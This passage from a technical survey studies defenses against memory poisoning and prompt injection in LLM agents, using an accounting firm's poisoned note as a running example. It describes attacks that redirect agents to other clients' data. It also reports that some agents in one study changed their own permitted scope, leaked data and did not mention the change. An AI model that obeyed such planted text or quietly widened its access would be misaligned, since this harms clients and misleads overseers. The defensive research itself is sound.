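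Hublet and colleagues divide the events in MFOTL rules into three kinds: those the enforcer can suppress, those it can cause, and those it can only observe. A rule is enforceable if, whenever new events arrive after a compliant trace, the enforcer can keep the trace compliant by suppressing some of them, causing other events, or both. Every enforceable rule is a safety property, but some safety properties aren't enforceable. For example, "no outsider ever emails the firm an instruction" is a safety property because one such email breaks it permanently, but the firm can't enforce it because it can't control what outsiders send.

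Hublet and colleagues consider rules of the form ALWAYS φ, where φ doesn't depend on the future. They prove that no algorithm can decide for every such rule whether it is enforceable, provided that some event is only observable and some suppressable event has at least two arguments. But they also give a simple grammar for violation formulas that is enough to express every enforceable rule of this form:

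$$\psi ::= \text{false} \mid s(\dots) \mid \neg c(\dots) \mid \psi\wedge\varphi \mid \psi\vee\psi \mid \exists x.\,\psi$$

Here *s* is a suppressable event, *c* is a causable event, and φ is any MFOTL formula, provided that ψ as a whole doesn't depend on the future. Each violation then involves either an event the enforcer can remove or a missing event it can supply. An enforceable rule might not be written in this form at first, and an engineer may have to find the equivalent version by hand.

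R2 already has the right form. Its violation formula begins with read(s, d, t′), so the firm can enforce it if the gateway can refuse reads. The promise to erase a departed client's entries within 30 days also fits, once the firm rewrites it to look back from the deadline:

> ¬erase(m) ∧ stored(t, m) ∧ ONCE[30 days, ∞) depart(t)

If Acme left on June 1 and m17 is still in the store when the clock event for July 1 arrives, the enforcer can cause erase(m17) itself.

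Every enforceable rule has an enforcer that leaves compliant traces unchanged. But even a perfect enforcer of R2 can block harmless work, because the rule itself forbids some joint reports.

### Gates at the write, the load and the read

The firm could block the attack at the write, the load or the read. Later gates have more information. Suppose the gates at the write and the load refuse everything untrusted, and the gate at the read enforces R2.

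| Gate | Information available | Harmless work it blocks | Harm it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write (event 3) | the source of m17, but not who will load it or why | saving anything useful from outside mail | instructions that the agent obeys without saving them; a colleague's mistaken note |
| Load (event 6) | m17's label and the session's client, but not what the agent will do next | loading m17 for Acme's invoice format | instructions in mail fetched during s2; a colleague's mistaken note |
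| Read (event 7) | all of the above and the ledger's owner | joint reports in sessions that loaded m17 | the same, and any other harm from m17, such as a false figure in Acme's accounts |

Suppose in one month the agent saves 200 harmless notes from email, sessions load those notes 900 times, and 12 joint reports use at least one of them. Refusing untrusted writes would lose all 200 notes, and refusing untrusted loads would cause 900 refusals. The gate at the read would interrupt only the 12 reports, and a partner could approve each one. For this rule, it is best to label m17 at the write and block at the read. However, the gate at the read doesn't prevent the other harm m17 can do once the model has read it.

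Where the gate goes also depends on how the agent loads memory. In a system like HERMES, loading memory isn't a tool call, so a gate on tool calls can block the ledger read but not the load.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a defense, RTW-A, that restricts different kinds of stored text in different ways. It blocks writes to configuration files, because agents load these files automatically and rarely need to edit them. Agents can still write to ordinary work files, but a session can't load one that contains untrusted text while it can still take high-risk actions. A new memory must fit a fixed format before it counts as trusted. For Acme's invoices, the format might have fields for the currency and the date order, which leave little room for an instruction. Some outside text, such as a new email, can't be screened in advance, so a session can't take high-risk actions after reading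 it.

The paper proves that, under RTW-A, no attacker's text can pass from a stored file into a model's context and then drive a high-risk action. The proof assumes that the runtime controls every load, that everything the model writes after reading untrusted text is labeled untrusted, and that the model can never remove the label. The paper's list of high-risk actions covers those that spread an attack, so the accounting firm would have to add ledger reads. In a test on one agent framework, RTW-A stopped every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They say normal work continued but don't report how often RTW-A blocked harmless operations.

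### Attempts and completed reads

If a gate refuses event 7, the agent has tried to read Birch's ledger but hasn't read it. Ferrando's AgenticRV, a software layer that connects monitors to agents, makes this distinction. Adapters turn activity in an agent framework or protocol into events, and each monitor receives only the fields it needs. A decision manager combines the monitors' verdicts and chooses a reaction, such as blocking the call. Some adapters can hold an operation until the monitors return their verdicts, but others can only report it.

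Suppose a monitor checks the rule "the agent never requests another client's ledger" and the gate blocks every operation while the rule is violated. One such request violates the rule permanently, even if the gate refuses it, so the gate then also blocks harmless reads of Acme's own ledger. Stopping everything may be right for a session that the firm wants to abandon. Otherwise, the gate should check whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened. R2's violation formula already does this, because it looks for earlier writes and loads and ignores refused reads.

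For rules that count reads, the monitor should count requests, as with the spending cap, and remove a request from the count when the gate refuses it. Otherwise, an agent that keeps trying can use up a legitimate allowance on refused requests.

Let $u$ be the sequence of completed operations, $x$ the one waiting at the gate, and $L$ the set of sequences that the rule permits. The gate should release $x$ only if $ux \in L$. Ferrando proves that the completed operations always stay within $L$ under four conditions, each of which the accounting firm could easily fail to meet:

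- Every operation passes through a gate. If the agent can open the books with its own program, the gate never receives the request.
- The system checks and carries out operations one at a time. Otherwise, a partner could revoke an approval after the gate has checked it but before the payment goes out.
- The gate waits for the monitor and rejects every operation that would break the rule. A monitor that answers late, or that receives too little data to decide correctly, doesn't meet this condition.
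- A rejection or failure actually stops the operation. A gate that lets calls through when the monitor crashes breaks this condition.

The proof is a short induction. The empty sequence is in $L$, a refused operation adds nothing to $u$, and the gate releases $x$ only when $ux$ is in $L$.

### Taking the client out of the tool call

The accounting agent's ledger tool probably takes the client's name as an argument. When the agent asks for Birch's ledger, the server checks that the credential covers Birch and returns the ledger. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this standard check is inadequate for agents, because text from outsiders can influence which client the model names. In the paper's design, the tool has no client argument. The server reads the client from a signed credential and restricts every database query to that client.

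They tested this idea in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The agent worked for one hotel, but its credential covered three. One version of the tool had a hotel argument and checked it correctly, and another had no hotel argument. The third kept the argument and included an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. They used the server's log, not the agent's account, to determine whether data had leaked.

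The table covers the 130 trials in which the user gave an ordinary-sounding reason to fetch another hotel's figures, such as wanting to compare hotels.

| Tool | Trials | Agent visibly tried | Other hotel's data returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel argument, checked by server | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 12, none through the tool |
| Hotel argument and a written instruction | 33 | 0 | 0 |

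With the ordinary check, the server granted every request the agents made. More obvious attacks, such as a fake order from management, succeeded in 46 of 132 trials with this tool and in none of 108 with the other two.

Models given the written instruction also leaked no data, but only Claude and three GPT-5.6 models received it. The GPT-5.6 models had refused these requests even without it, so the evidence that it helps comes from Claude, which leaked data in 18 of 18 trials without the instruction and in 0 of 18 with it. A later model might respond differently to the instruction, but no model can choose the hotel when the tool has no hotel argument.

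The 12 leaks without a hotel argument happened because the test stored the permitted scope where some agents could change it. None of the 12 agents mentioned the change in its answer. In the company's real system, the scope is part of a signed credential, and the server refused all seven missing or invalid credentials that the researchers sent. The defense therefore requires both removing the argument and preventing the agent from changing the scope.

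Baig and colleagues list four assumptions: all data passes through the restricted path, the credential lists the right tenants, nothing changes the scope during a connection, and no connection is reused for someone else. The company's live system uses the weaker of their two designs, in which application code adds the restriction, so a program that bypasses that code can read every tenant's data.

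Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee only confines an agent to the tenants its credential covers. When a tool has to work on one of several permitted tenants, the design lets the agent choose from a list. The accounting agent's credential covers both clients, so the agent could still choose Birch while working for Acme.

The firm can solve most of this problem by issuing a new credential for each session, limited to that session's client. Event 7 would then fail without any monitor or any record of m17. A joint report would need a credential for both clients, and a partner would have to request it when opening the session, before the agent has read anything. Within that session, a poisoned note could still make the agent mix the two clients' data.

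### Labels that stay with the memory

For sessions with access to both clients, the firm still needs to limit how the agent uses m17. Three recent designs store the necessary history with the memory entry, so the gate doesn't need a trace that goes back to s1.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, sign every entry, add it to a log that reveals tampering, and record which earlier entries influenced it. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry *c* gets the worst level among its strongly linked parents:

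$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p:\ w(p,c) > \tau} \text{trust}(p).$$

If every link on a path from an untrusted entry is stronger than the threshold τ, this rule marks every entry on the path as untrusted. This is the paper's main theorem, and it follows from applying the rule at each step. A gate then refuses sensitive actions that rely on untrusted entries.

The weak point is estimating the weights. If no link exceeds τ, the new entry counts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou simulate weights that start at 0.9 and shrink by 30% at each step. The fifth link then has weight $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, so with τ = 0.3 the fifth entry derived from m17 would count as trusted. They recommend setting τ to at most 0.1 for chains of this length. An operator can also treat entries without strong links as untrusted, but this causes more false alarms. In tests with scripted attacks, the full system stopped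 all three types, while signatures alone stopped only one. An authentic signature on m18 proves that the agent wrote it but doesn't show whether m17 is trustworthy.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that lineage is the wrong basis for trust because attackers can break the links, for example when an agent paraphrases a poisoned page or a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text. Louck's system, TMA-NM, instead sets a memory entry's authority when it is written, based on the channel it came through. Anything derived from an untrusted entry stays untrusted. If an untrusted entry supplies the key value in a consequential action, the action needs support from two independent trusted sources or a single-use approval from the user for that exact action.

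This could handle the joint report better than R2 does if the firm classed ledger reads as consequential. If m17 describes only an invoice format, it didn't supply the name "Birch", so the read can go ahead. But the gate has to determine which entry supplied the value. In one study, Louck did this by matching text, a method Louck acknowledges an attacker could evade.

Louck proves three results by exhaustively checking a model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Gates that rely on content or breakable links can fail, as can a gate without labels set when an entry is written. Louck's own gate is safe in all 3,270 reachable states. A further check, partly by hand, extends the safety result toward any number of entries and sessions. All the results assume that the channel labels are correct. The result against gates that rely on links also assumes that paraphrasing breaks the link,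 so it doesn't apply to a harness that records every source reliably.

In tests on eight models, attacks that disguised the origin of a memory succeeded 68% of the time with no defense, 47% with lineage and never with TMA-NM. Louck also reports that about 78% of Trojan Hippo attacks, in which one untrusted tool result plants a dormant instruction to send data out, succeeded both with lineage and with no defense. However, Louck tested a reimplementation of lineage, and attributes its failure to the fact that the attacker's address didn't conflict with any registered value. The gate that Ouyang and Hou describe doesn't need such a conflict, because it checks the trust levels of the entries an argument derives from, so their system might have done better.

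*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further and stops the agent from reading untrusted memory at all. As in FIDES, the agent receives a reference to m17 instead of its text, and a separate model without tools searches the store. If the agent needs the text itself, a confirmation screen shows the exact words to the user or to a verifying model. If the user or model accepts them, the system creates a trusted copy.

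They prove two theorems. *Action Integrity* means that every value passed to a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or accepted, word for word, for that tool. *Reasoning Integrity* compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that have the same typed inputs, random choices and schedule but different untrusted memories. If everything shown on the confirmation screens is the same, including the decisions, then the agent behaves the same way:

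$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \implies Beh(\rho_1) = Beh(\rho_2).$$

This is a form of noninterference, which a monitor can't establish from one trace. PerMIT achieves it by restricting what the agent can read.

The proof assistant Lean 4 has checked both theorems for the single-user core, for runs of any length. The proofs for shared memory have not been machine-checked, and there is no proof that a deployed harness matches the formal model. Both theorems assume correct source labels, stored entries that never change, and screens that show what is really there. Action Integrity also assumes that users mean what they accept. When a language model did the checks, no attack succeeded in the Trojan Hippo tests, but it wrongly rejected between 3% and 34% of harmless requests, depending on the models.

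An acceptance in PerMIT also has no expiry date and isn't tied to a task. If a partner accepts "Birch" as a value for the ledger tool during a joint report, the agent can use that value again months later in a session for Acme. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave context-specific approvals to future work.

### Why the firm still needs a monitor

A temporal rule can supply that missing context. If the violation formula includes ¬ONCE[0, 7 days] approve(t, t′), last spring's acceptance no longer permits a read today. Temporal rules also handle changes during a session. If a partner withdraws permission for a joint report at 11:00, a credential issued at 9:00 may keep working until it expires, but a gate that checks for revocations can block the next read.

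Structural isolation is hardest when the agent has legitimate work for both clients, because a session for a joint report must be able to read both sets of books. The firm can still restrict what the agent does afterward, for example by forbidding it to send anything to Acme once it has read Birch's ledger in the same session. Reading either ledger and emailing Acme may each be acceptable on their own, so the rule has to refer to the order of these actions.

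Removing an argument from a tool also removes evidence of attempts to misuse it. Baig and colleagues point out that when a tool has no hotel argument, an agent can't make a well-formed request for another hotel's data, so the log contains no attempt. The accounting firm might never learn that m17, an attempt to redirect every session that loaded it, was in its memory store. Another gap in Baig and colleagues' audit log is that it records which tables a query used but not which tenant it selected. If an agent with access to several tenants queries the wrong one, the log entry looks the same as one for a correct query. An event that names both the session's client and the ledger's owner would fix this.

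Finally, isolation can fail without anyone noticing. In the database that Baig and colleagues studied, 15.72% of the rows in one relationship linked to a record that belonged to another tenant. A query that filtered by tenant only in its main table would have returned other hotels' guests. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the design forbade agents to receive entries outside their scope, but only a live test revealed that the check between fleets was missing.

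R1 is well suited to finding such faults if the log shows the owner of every record returned, including linked ones. If each Acme session has a credential for Acme alone, R1 should never fire in those sessions, so a single alarm is strong evidence that the isolation has failed.
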